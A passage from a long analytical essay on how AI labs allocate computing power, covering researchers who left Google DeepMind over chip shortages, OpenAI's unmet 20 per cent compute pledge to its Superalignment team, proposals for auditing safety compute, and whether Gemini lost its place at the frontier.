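DeepMind's rules may strengthen this pull. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖圆, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the lab requires researchers to spend most of their time on one main project, to which it assigns compute. A researcher who uses up the project's quota may have to borrow from another team and repay it with debugging help or a future favour. This system favours people with many friends in the lab and skills that others need, while a newcomer with an unfashionable idea has little to offer in exchange for compute.

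The risk that a lab will take chips back hurts long projects more than short ones. Some people abandoned their work after Google's quarter-long pause in 2024, according to Dai. If there is a 20 per cent chance of such a pause in any quarter, a three-month project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing undisturbed, but a two-year project has only a 17 per cent chance. A researcher who has lived through one pause therefore has good reason to choose the three-month project, even if the lab treats both alike.

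The size of a project matters too. Someone who needs a handful of chips can usually get some work done with Google's pool for individual researchers, and the flagship model gets tens of thousands. Researchers probably fare worst when their idea is too big for the pool but has no place in the next Gemini.

Some researchers eventually leave, which makes the lab's chip allocation look better than it was. If the ten researchers who most want chips for robotics resign, the lab has fewer unmet requests for robotics the following year. Managers could then conclude that demand for robotics research was never very high.

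### What the researchers say they lost

In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell him, so he wanted to build AI that understood images better. After talking to colleagues, he quickly concluded that he would never get enough computing power for the project at Google, and he left.

He does not describe asking for chips and being refused, so managers may never have considered his idea. His account is consistent with a shortage that discourages people from asking, but it doesn't establish what Google would have decided. He also gave Bloomberg a second explanation, that the top labs feel they must build the best coding model because "no one wants to be second to AGI". That priority could have stopped his project even without a shortage.

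Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and then on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the later stage of building a model. In this stage, developers refine the model with specialised data or reward it for good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier, but they were not sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024.

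His complaint differs from Dai's because post-training is part of making the flagship model. The chips he wanted were probably going to another stage of the same model, and Google could have given him more without allocating any more to exploratory research. They mainly disagreed about how to build Gemini. Labs have since made reinforcement learning central to their models, so he was right about its importance, though Google may have had good reasons to wait.

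Anna Goldie says Google offered her extra compute to stay. She told Bloomberg that her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, now has about that much, after raising $335 million. Google could therefore find a substantial number of chips when it badly wanted to keep someone. Unless those chips were idle, another team would have had to give them up.

The most senior person to lose compute was Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him back from his start-up, Character.AI. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

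Shazeer's note is better evidence than a founder's later recollection because he wrote it at the time and was not promoting a start-up. It supports the claim that his team lost chips, but it does not establish why he left. *硅谷AI现状* (量子位 [QbitAI], 2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting, nevertheless presents the lack of compute as the reason. In the public farewell that Quartz (2026) quoted, Shazeer called the decision difficult, praised his colleagues and did not mention compute.

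He had other quarrels with Google. Varnham O'Regan and Woo reported in *Google's $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company's Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts* that he had clashed with colleagues over politics on internal forums and that Google had deleted his posts. He announced his departure two days before John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic, according to Axios. A rival lab can offer a star researcher money and a leading model as well as chips, so the timing alone is weak evidence that they left over compute.

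Nearly all of these cases belong to the third level of contest, in which projects inside a lab compete with each other.

| Account | What competed for the chips | Level of contest |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's visual reasoning project, 2025 | Higher-priority work such as improving Gemini | Third |
| Projects paused in 2024 | A large training run | Third |
| Antonoglou's post-training work | Probably other stages of building Gemini | Third |
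| McGrath's colleagues | The flagship model | Third |
| Shazeer's team, 2026 | "Another project" | Third, if that project was also in the lab |
| Goldie's offer | Unknown | She described no loss |
| Unnamed researchers, 2026 | Paying customers | First |

The claim that customers took researchers' chips rests on unnamed employees, who told Bloomberg they sometimes felt this was happening. None of the named researchers describes a particular project that lost its chips to a customer. The dates also suggest that Gemini, the flagship, was crowding out other research before customers were. McGrath left in 2023 and the pause came in 2024, well before Google's huge TPU deals with Anthropic in late 2025 and 2026. Those deals may have made the shortage worse.

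Some of the later cases could still result from a loss at a higher level, because a lab that gets fewer chips than it expected has to cut something. 量子位 reports that Hassabis had long complained that his projects got too little compute, and that this contributed to his decision to step down. If that is right, the lab was losing a second-level contest with the rest of Google.

One of Cai's sources said senior leaders in Google Cloud expected Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, to ease the tension with DeepMind over TPUs. He might do so by asking only for the TPUs Gemini needs, which would leave the lab's exploratory projects short of chips.

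Outside Google, the clearest possible case of customers crowding out an internal team is SpaceX's Grok Imagine team. Udinmwen describes Elon Musk as sidelining the team while SpaceX rents out chips, but nobody has shown that the team's share of chips went to a customer.

### Where the work went

Several of the researchers who left have taken their projects to new companies, and Google supports at least two of these.

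| Company | Founders from Google | Work | Google's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elorian | Andrew Dai | Visual reasoning | Bloomberg mentions none |
| Reflection AI | Ioannis Antonoglou, Misha Laskin | Openly available models | Bloomberg mentions none |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini | AI for designing chips | Bloomberg mentions none |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without reliance on language models | Google Cloud supplies Nvidia GPUs |
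| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Automating research in machine learning, science and engineering | Alphabet invested at the founding; Google Cloud supplies compute |

Silver led the work on AlphaGo. In June, Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Silver's London company had chosen Google Cloud to run its new "superlearners" on Nvidia's latest systems. According to 肖圆, Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and Google Cloud is its supplier. 肖圆 argues that DeepMind was certainly able to do this research, but questions how much room it still had for it.

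The founders who left and now rent from Google Cloud moved from the third level of contest to the first, and a contract now protects their access to chips. Silver's company uses Nvidia chips, so it takes no TPUs from DeepMind, but it uses space and electricity that Google could have given to its own researchers.

Google can gain from this arrangement even when the research is promising. For example, a project might need 1,000 GPUs for a year, which would rent for about $100 million, and have a 5 per cent chance of producing something worth $1 billion. Its expected value to Google is $50 million, less than the rent, so Google should refuse to fund it. If more optimistic investors pay for it instead, Google Cloud collects the $100 million whether or not the idea works, and Alphabet can buy a small stake in case it does. But Google gives up most of the reward if the project succeeds.

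The research also continues outside Google, so it is not lost to the world. The founders told Bloomberg that they have had better access to compute since leaving and can use it without worrying that a change of priorities will end their work. Dai said of the compute a start-up has paid for, "No one’s going to take it away from you."

Kahn and Goldman (2026) point out in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that new labs can devote most of their chips to research because they have few customers to serve. But they may struggle to get as many chips as they want, because Nvidia gives priority to its biggest buyers. In January 2026, Murati's company, Thinking Machines, lost three members of its founding team to OpenAI in one week. Kahn and Goldman suggest that access to compute may have been a factor, although a former OpenAI researcher told them that the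 departures had more to do with money.

During the shortage, some cloud companies also began demanding contracts of several years from start-ups, with up to 30 per cent of the price in advance and sometimes a guarantor, according to 量子位. It reports that an H100 cost $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, 1,000 of them for three years would cost about $62 million, with as much as $18.5 million due at the start. A junior researcher whose project Google paused for a quarter probably can't raise that, though a Nobel laureate or a co-inventor of AlphaGo can do so quickly, so the junior researcher's idea is more likely to disappear.

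### The projects nobody counts

The people who describe crowding out in public are mostly those who left and, like Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie, now have companies to promote. McGrath, for example, is chief scientist at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. Reporters are less likely to hear from researchers who accepted losing their chips and now work happily on Gemini, or from those whose lost projects were bad ideas.

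Still, the accounts are believable on their main point, that compute went to the flagship, because the witnesses left at different times for different companies and agree on it. Google did not deny this in its statement to Bloomberg. It said it allocates compute "to the most important priorities", which is the practice the researchers complained about. The accounts cannot show how much research Google lost, or whether it was better than what replaced it.

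A count of refused requests would help, but it would miss people like Dai who never asked. The bids recorded in Google's internal market for training chips are incomplete in the same way, because a team that expects to be outbid may not bid. A better measure would be the number and share of chips that exploratory research received each year, along with a survey of what researchers would have attempted with more. Google could collect both but has not published either.

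The end of the shortage would also help show why Google neglected work like Dai's. If the surplus that appeared in part of the market in late November reaches Google and the company restarts such work, the shortage was probably the reason. If Google has plenty of chips and still gives none to such work, its research priorities have probably changed.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Universities offer the best-measured example of researchers running short of compute. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models. They counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic labs built about 65 per cent of large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. In papers at a leading conference in 2021, teams with authors from industry reported hardware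 about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware.

Academics kept doing research but changed subjects. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications. Where such words were 10 per cent more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams was 1.7 per cent lower (2.8 per cent lower in language modelling). Many academics turned to studying models that companies had trained and released. The number of papers at the same conference that studied BERT, a Google language model, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

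An earlier study, Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), also found a gap between universities. In its sample of 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, large companies and the top 50 universities had increased their presence since deep learning took off in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the widening gap with other universities to differences in access to compute.

This looks like what Dai describes, where people choose questions that fit the chips they can get. But the comparison is loose, because professors and company researchers differ in pay, tastes and engineering support, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic work was more varied to begin with. A DeepMind team that loses 1,000 chips still has access to Gemini and colleagues who know how to run a large cluster. The university figures show that researchers without compute move to other subjects, but not how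 many chips a Google team would have to lose before it did the same.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study how easily researchers' thinking can replace compute at frontier AI labs. If the two are easy to substitute, a team that loses chips can carry on by designing its experiments more carefully, but otherwise its untested ideas pile up.

They inferred the answer from how labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. In their basic model, a lab that minimizes its costs chooses its compute *K* and its number of researchers *H* so that *K*/*H* is proportional to (*w*/*r*)^*σ*, where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. They are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which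 case adding more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58 using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate fell to about zero in a second model, in which what matters is how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. A value of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

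These results imply very different losses for a team short of compute. If the two inputs count equally and a team loses half its compute, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that its effective research effort falls by about 27 per cent. If the inputs are perfect complements, it falls by half. With no compute at all, the team would keep about a third of its effort at an elasticity of 2.58 and none with perfect complements.

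The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not change the estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could then be "badly wrong", because their assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

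Even so, the idea behind the second model explains how researchers can feel shorter of compute while the lab's fleet of chips grows. Suppose each of a team's experiments has to be 1 per cent of the size of the flagship run for the results to carry over. When the flagship run takes 100 units of compute, a team with 10 units can run ten experiments. If the flagship run later takes 1,000 units and the team has 30, it can run only three, despite having three times as much compute as before. Former employees similarly told Bloomberg that until fairly recently, models were small enough that a meaningful project needed much less compute.

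More recent theory does not resolve the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress if experiments and model capabilities are strong complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer divides its researchers and compute to get the most research from them, and leaves to future work how compute is divided among all its uses in research. That simplification is reasonable for a model of AI progress, but it assumes away the problem that Google's researchers complain about.

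### Does scarcity make researchers more inventive?

Sundar Pichai tells researchers who want more chips that some constraint makes them more inventive. The history of the field partly supports him. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute reported in the original papers. About half of the improvements would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, which would rent for about $41,000 a quarter at the March 2026 price. Shazeer and his colleagues used a single machine with eight older GPUs for the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

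*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that some improvements do not depend on more compute, so researchers could keep making models better even if the total supply stopped growing.

But Barnett's figures show that researchers can do important work with few chips, which is a different claim from Pichai's. Barnett notes that the leading labs had relatively abundant compute during the period he studied, so scarcity did not produce most of these ideas. He suggests that a real shortage would make people run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, and might change which kinds of idea they look for. DeepSeek, which has worked under American export controls, developed 5 of the 17 improvements he lists for its own model, but this is weak evidence for Pichai's claim because developers tend to cite their own work.

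Barnett also counts only successes. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, a lab needs ten times the compute that the published paper reports, plus more to check whether the successful idea still works in a large model. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. After two years, a researcher whose allotment stays the same would have less than a quarter of her original capacity relative to these requirements.

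Dai partly agrees with Pichai. He told Bloomberg that he looks for staff who have worked with limited resources, so that Elorian gets the most from its chips. But Elorian knows how many chips it has. A researcher with 50 chips guaranteed for a year can plan a series of experiments that fit on them, which she couldn't do with 200 chips that might be taken away next week. If her work is paused for three months, she mainly learns to avoid long projects.

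A shortage also rewards some kinds of creativity more than others. If Gemini work always comes first, a researcher may get more chips by spending an afternoon rewriting her proposal to sound useful to Gemini than by spending months halving the compute her experiment needs. Pichai mentioned methods that use less memory, which are valuable because they make every large model cheaper to run, but they don't make up for a visual reasoning project that never began. He is also much more likely to hear about teams that found a way around the shortage than about teams that gave up.

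Google could test whether he is right by randomly assigning some exploratory teams a small allotment of chips, guaranteed for a year, and others a larger one that managers could take back at any time. If constraint itself makes people inventive, the teams with fewer chips should produce more per chip used. If those teams also produce more in total, the security of the allotment probably matters more than its size.

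## Reserved compute: safety research and the 20 per cent pledge

Safety research, which aims to stop AI models from causing harm, easily loses compute to other work because it earns no direct revenue and its results are hard to measure. A safety team cannot prove its worth in a quick trial, the way Meta's advertising engineers can, because the disaster it makes less likely would probably not have happened anyway.

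Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, of which the lab would bear $100 billion. A project that needs $125 million worth of chips would lower the chance of the accident by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction is worth $500 million to the world but only $50 million to the lab, so the lab would make more money by renting out the chips.

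Some safety work is less exposed to competition for compute because customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions, but research on how to control future models has no customers yet. In September 2026, industry insiders told Axios that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

One remedy is reserved compute, a share that a lab sets aside in advance for one purpose. Managers can cut an ordinary quota at the next budget meeting, and a reserve protects researchers better only if managers leave it alone when chips are short.

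### OpenAI's promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Leike wrote at the time that 20 per cent "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

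A source told Fortune that OpenAI did not explain to the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The pledge could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Whichever it meant, OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not of compute it acquired later. Suppose a lab makes the same promise when it has 10,000 chips and has 100,000 by the fourth year. The percentages in brackets are shares of the lab's total that year.

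| Year | Total chips | 20 per cent each year | 5 per cent each year | Mostly in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) |
| 2 | 22,000 | 2,000 (9.1%) | 500 (2.3%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 46,000 | 2,000 (4.3%) | 500 (1.1%) | 200 (0.4%) |
| 4 | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 500 (0.5%) | 1,600 (1.6%) |

Even on the most generous reading, the safety team ends up with 2 per cent of the lab's chips. Tenfold growth in four years is also slow by the industry's standards. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a little over two years.

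The team in the example still has its 2,000 chips in the fourth year, so it can do everything it could do in the first. But if its experiments have to grow with the flagship model to stay informative, it can run fewer of them each year.

### What the team received

OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 per cent, according to the half-dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn. The team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune.

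The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. A source said that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Using old hardware would technically meet the promise, which covered only compute secured by July 2023. Supplying 1 or 2 per cent a year would too, if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. The team lasted less than a year.

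In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get compute after that, having lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble went back to the team's beginning. On either account, the team had to argue for compute that a real reserve would have guaranteed.

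Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Compute was only part of the dispute. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

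OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each model. They emphasised testing models under development over theoretical ways to make later ones safe. Kahn quotes neither of them on the 20 per cent pledge.

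OpenAI moved the researchers into its main research organisation. Holmes defended the move in his headline, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building the next model may learn more about it and influence it more. But without a team budget, they have to compete for chips project by project, and outsiders have no total allocation to check.

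Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some were probably disappointed members of the team. They also had reason to keep quiet, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Their claim that the team's allotment was small is convincing, because they agreed on it and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name.

The wording of the pledge makes it slightly harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise. The company promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to one team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. It could have argued that other teams' work made up the difference, but it did not make that argument to Fortune.

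This contest took place inside the lab, at the third level. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cloud for its chips, and slow supply may have made everyone's requests harder to meet. But OpenAI had pledged a share of the compute it had already secured, and Kahn's sources blamed OpenAI's executives, not Microsoft, for the refusals.

### What labs and outsiders measure now

Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6 per cent of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent.

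The 6 per cent is a share of R&D compute, whereas OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured. If R&D takes between half and three quarters of Anthropic's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, safety work would get 3 to 4.5 per cent of the total. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, that would still be 36,000 to 54,000 H100-equivalents. The 6 per cent figure covers only one week, and a single large training run could change it considerably.

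Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures. It chose to report compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI give each lab's total compute without separating out safety, so they cannot be used to compare those labs' safety compute with Anthropic's.

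Several groups want labs to reserve or report more of their compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that in 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use. Gan adds that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The think tank IFP wants companies to have incentives, once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, to move resources from the risky work into making such research safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

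The choice of percentage is fairly arbitrary. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, bases its 25 per cent on the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that often goes on safety. The 205 points refer to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which the strongest public model at the time of October's Binance hack scored 169.

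*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for checking a lab's figures. Each company would log its computing jobs, classify them, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as something other than capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful). Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled.

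Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put these reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a Californian law that does not set a minimum share of compute for safety. They suggest later moving the reports to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), on the AI Futures Project's blog, mainly aims to slow the development of more powerful AI. Safety research would get only a small part of the compute taken from capabilities research. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of a company's compute to 19 per cent, while serving customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent and research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4 per cent to 11 per cent.

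### Does monitoring a product on sale count?

Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips. It uses 40 for safety research and another 40 to run classifiers, small models that check customers' requests for signs of misuse. It could report that either 4 or 8 per cent of its compute goes to safety, depending on whether it counts the classifiers.

The classifiers make the product safer, and may well prevent more harm this year than the research does. But running them is also part of selling the product. If requests double, the lab needs about 80 chips to check them, 40 more than before. If it takes those 40 from capabilities research, it can report that its safety share has risen from 8 per cent to 12 without running any new safety experiments.

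Safeguard classifiers would not count towards OpenAI's 2023 pledge, because the company described the new team's work as "in addition to" its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Dean and Larsen list the classifiers separately from research, which seems the best solution because a reader can then add the two figures together or see whether one has grown at the other's expense.

Some cases are still hard to categorize. Training a better classifier is research, even if the lab plans to use it on a product next month. Running a classifier on old conversations to discover a new kind of misuse is also research, although it looks the same as routine monitoring. An auditor would have to ask what the lab did with the results.

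### Should a lab fix the share in advance?

A fixed share of compute gives safety researchers some protection in a shortage. They can plan a two-year project without having to argue for compute every quarter, and their work does not depend on having someone as influential as Sutskever on the team. Outsiders can also check a percentage, unlike a promise to take safety seriously.

Gan models a lab that starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. If the lab had 1,000 chips, doubling the safety share would take 50 chips from one of the other uses. Taking them from customers would cut serving capacity by 11 per cent. If they came from capabilities research instead, that research would slow by about 5 per cent, because in Gan's model its pace rises only with the square root of its compute.

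The slower pace gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that will become available when capabilities research is finished. Gan finds that it is better to take the chips from customers if customers will have more than about 64 per cent of compute after capabilities research ends. If they will have less, capabilities research should contribute as well. The threshold also depends on how much a lab already spends on research. At one frontier lab, at least 73 per cent of compute spending in 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, it is better in Gan's model to take the chips from capabilities research.

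Gan also finds that committing to a constant share has little downside, even before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety work also advances capabilities. If the chips for safety work are taken from those serving customers, it is better to use more of them early, because what researchers learn then reduces all the later risk. A lab that left most of its contribution to the fourth year would be doing the opposite. These results come from a simulation built on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about risk, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how much safer a lab would be.

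One objection to reserving compute is that the lab may waste it. If a 25-person team suddenly got a fifth of a large lab's compute, it might not have enough good experiments to run. Lending would reduce the waste. A team with 200 reserved chips that needs only 120 this week could lend the other 80 if it could get them back within minutes, as Google's managers can with chips they lend to training teams. The team would also have to trust managers not to treat the loan as proof that it needed only 120.

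Relabelling is a more serious problem, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. If a lab has to spend 20 per cent of its compute on safety, its managers can meet the target by reclassifying existing work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This makes cheating harder, but a lab then gets no credit for some useful safety research.

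An auditor also has to know about all of the lab's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could misreport how it uses the compute that auditors can see, or do forbidden work on compute that they can't. Hidden chips matter less when a lab commits to a minimum number of safety chips than when it commits to a limit on capabilities research, because the auditor can confirm the minimum by inspecting the safety work. But to confirm a percentage, the auditor needs to know the total. A lab that declared 100,000 chips and used 20,000 of them for safety would appear to meet a 20 per cent target, but if it had another 50,000 undeclared chips, the true share would be about 13 per cent.

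Finally, much safety research needs few chips but requires access to the best models. A researcher testing whether an unreleased flagship model deceives its users may need only enough compute to question it for a few days, and a thousand chips would be of little use to her if she could only run last year's model. This objection is weaker for the work OpenAI planned in 2023, which involved automated researchers that use compute whenever they run. As AI agents do more of the research at frontier labs, safety teams will probably need more chips to keep up.

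A lab could promise its safety researchers both a minimum number of chips and access to each new flagship model well before release. Early access would use relatively little compute, and the researchers would know at once if the lab failed to provide it.

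## Whether fewer chips cost a lab its place at the frontier

On 7 August 2026, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of matching the best models again had "dropped to zero". Their case relied heavily on compute, which they called the "lifeblood of AI progress". They argued that Google had sold so much of it to Gemini's competitors, on such long contracts, that DeepMind would never get it back. Less than three months later, a new Gemini model ranked first on an independent index of model quality.

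### From chips to a forecast

Plenty of history supports the premise that progress depends on compute. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) recalled that Google's Meena, trained with over 14 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-2, was briefly the best language model in the world. Within months OpenAI released GPT-3, which was so much bigger that Meena's lead hardly mattered.

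But Patel and Nishball, writing for the same firm, made the opposite forecast about Google, predicting that Gemini would far outperform GPT-4 because Google had far more compute than anyone else. Gemini did not pull far ahead of its rivals, and in August 2026 Google's best released model trailed those of labs with far fewer chips. In both cases, the forecasters inferred too much about a lab's models from its supply of chips.

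Google had promised a great deal of compute to Anthropic, a rival. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's commitments in November 2025 at over a million TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought outright and 600,000 rented. At the time, SemiAnalysis counted the deal among a run of "win after win" for both DeepMind and Google Cloud. But the August estimate that a fifth of TPU shipments would go to Anthropic covered shipments through the end of 2027, so Google had yet to receive most of those chips.

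The weakest step in the argument is from DeepMind having fewer chips than it could have had to its having too few to lead. By Epoch AI's central estimate, DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025. Half of them could complete a training run five times as large as the top estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in about three and a half months. In practice it would take longer, because the chips are spread across many sites and some are serving users. Still, DeepMind probably had enough for at least one very large run if Google was willing to concentrate them on it. DeepMind could lose ground by running fewer experiments than its rivals, but it would still have some chance of leading.

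### Gemini from November 2025 to November 2026

Kan and colleagues agreed that Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world when Google released it in November 2025. After an update in February, Google released nothing above its smaller, cheaper Flash class for more than seven months. In May it announced Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. Google missed three release dates for the model, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Google told Nolan in August that it was still testing the model, but Kan and colleagues said the company had quietly cancelled it.

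| Date | Google's best model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | At or near the top |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (selected users) | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users) | First, by one point |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon (public) | Third, behind OpenAI and Anthropic |

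The standings from August onwards come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and combines the results in an Intelligence Index. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 23 points more than the February model, putting Google back among the top three labs.

A day after Artificial Analysis revised its index, Carbon led it narrowly with 59, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, as 老编聊科技's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026) reported. Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra on the old version of the index but was seven points behind it on the new one. Carbon came first in four of the index's nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both passed it within three weeks. Neon then scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its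 release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and anyone could use it from the day of its release.

A one-point lead on one index is weak evidence that Google had the best model, but it is enough to refute a forecast of zero. Carbon also came a close second to Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPx, SemiAnalysis' own new benchmark, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. Dylan Patel, a co-author of the August article, apologised publicly after Carbon's results. Zhang's *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) recounts that Patel's firm posted a joke "apology form" addressed to Demis Hassabis on 20 November.

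Kan and colleagues had also thought Meta and SpaceX's lab would probably overtake Gemini by the end of 2026. In mid-November, neither had a model above Neon on the index. Both had beaten Carbon in October on a test of office-style knowledge work, but Neon's score was higher than either of theirs.

### Why compute may still matter

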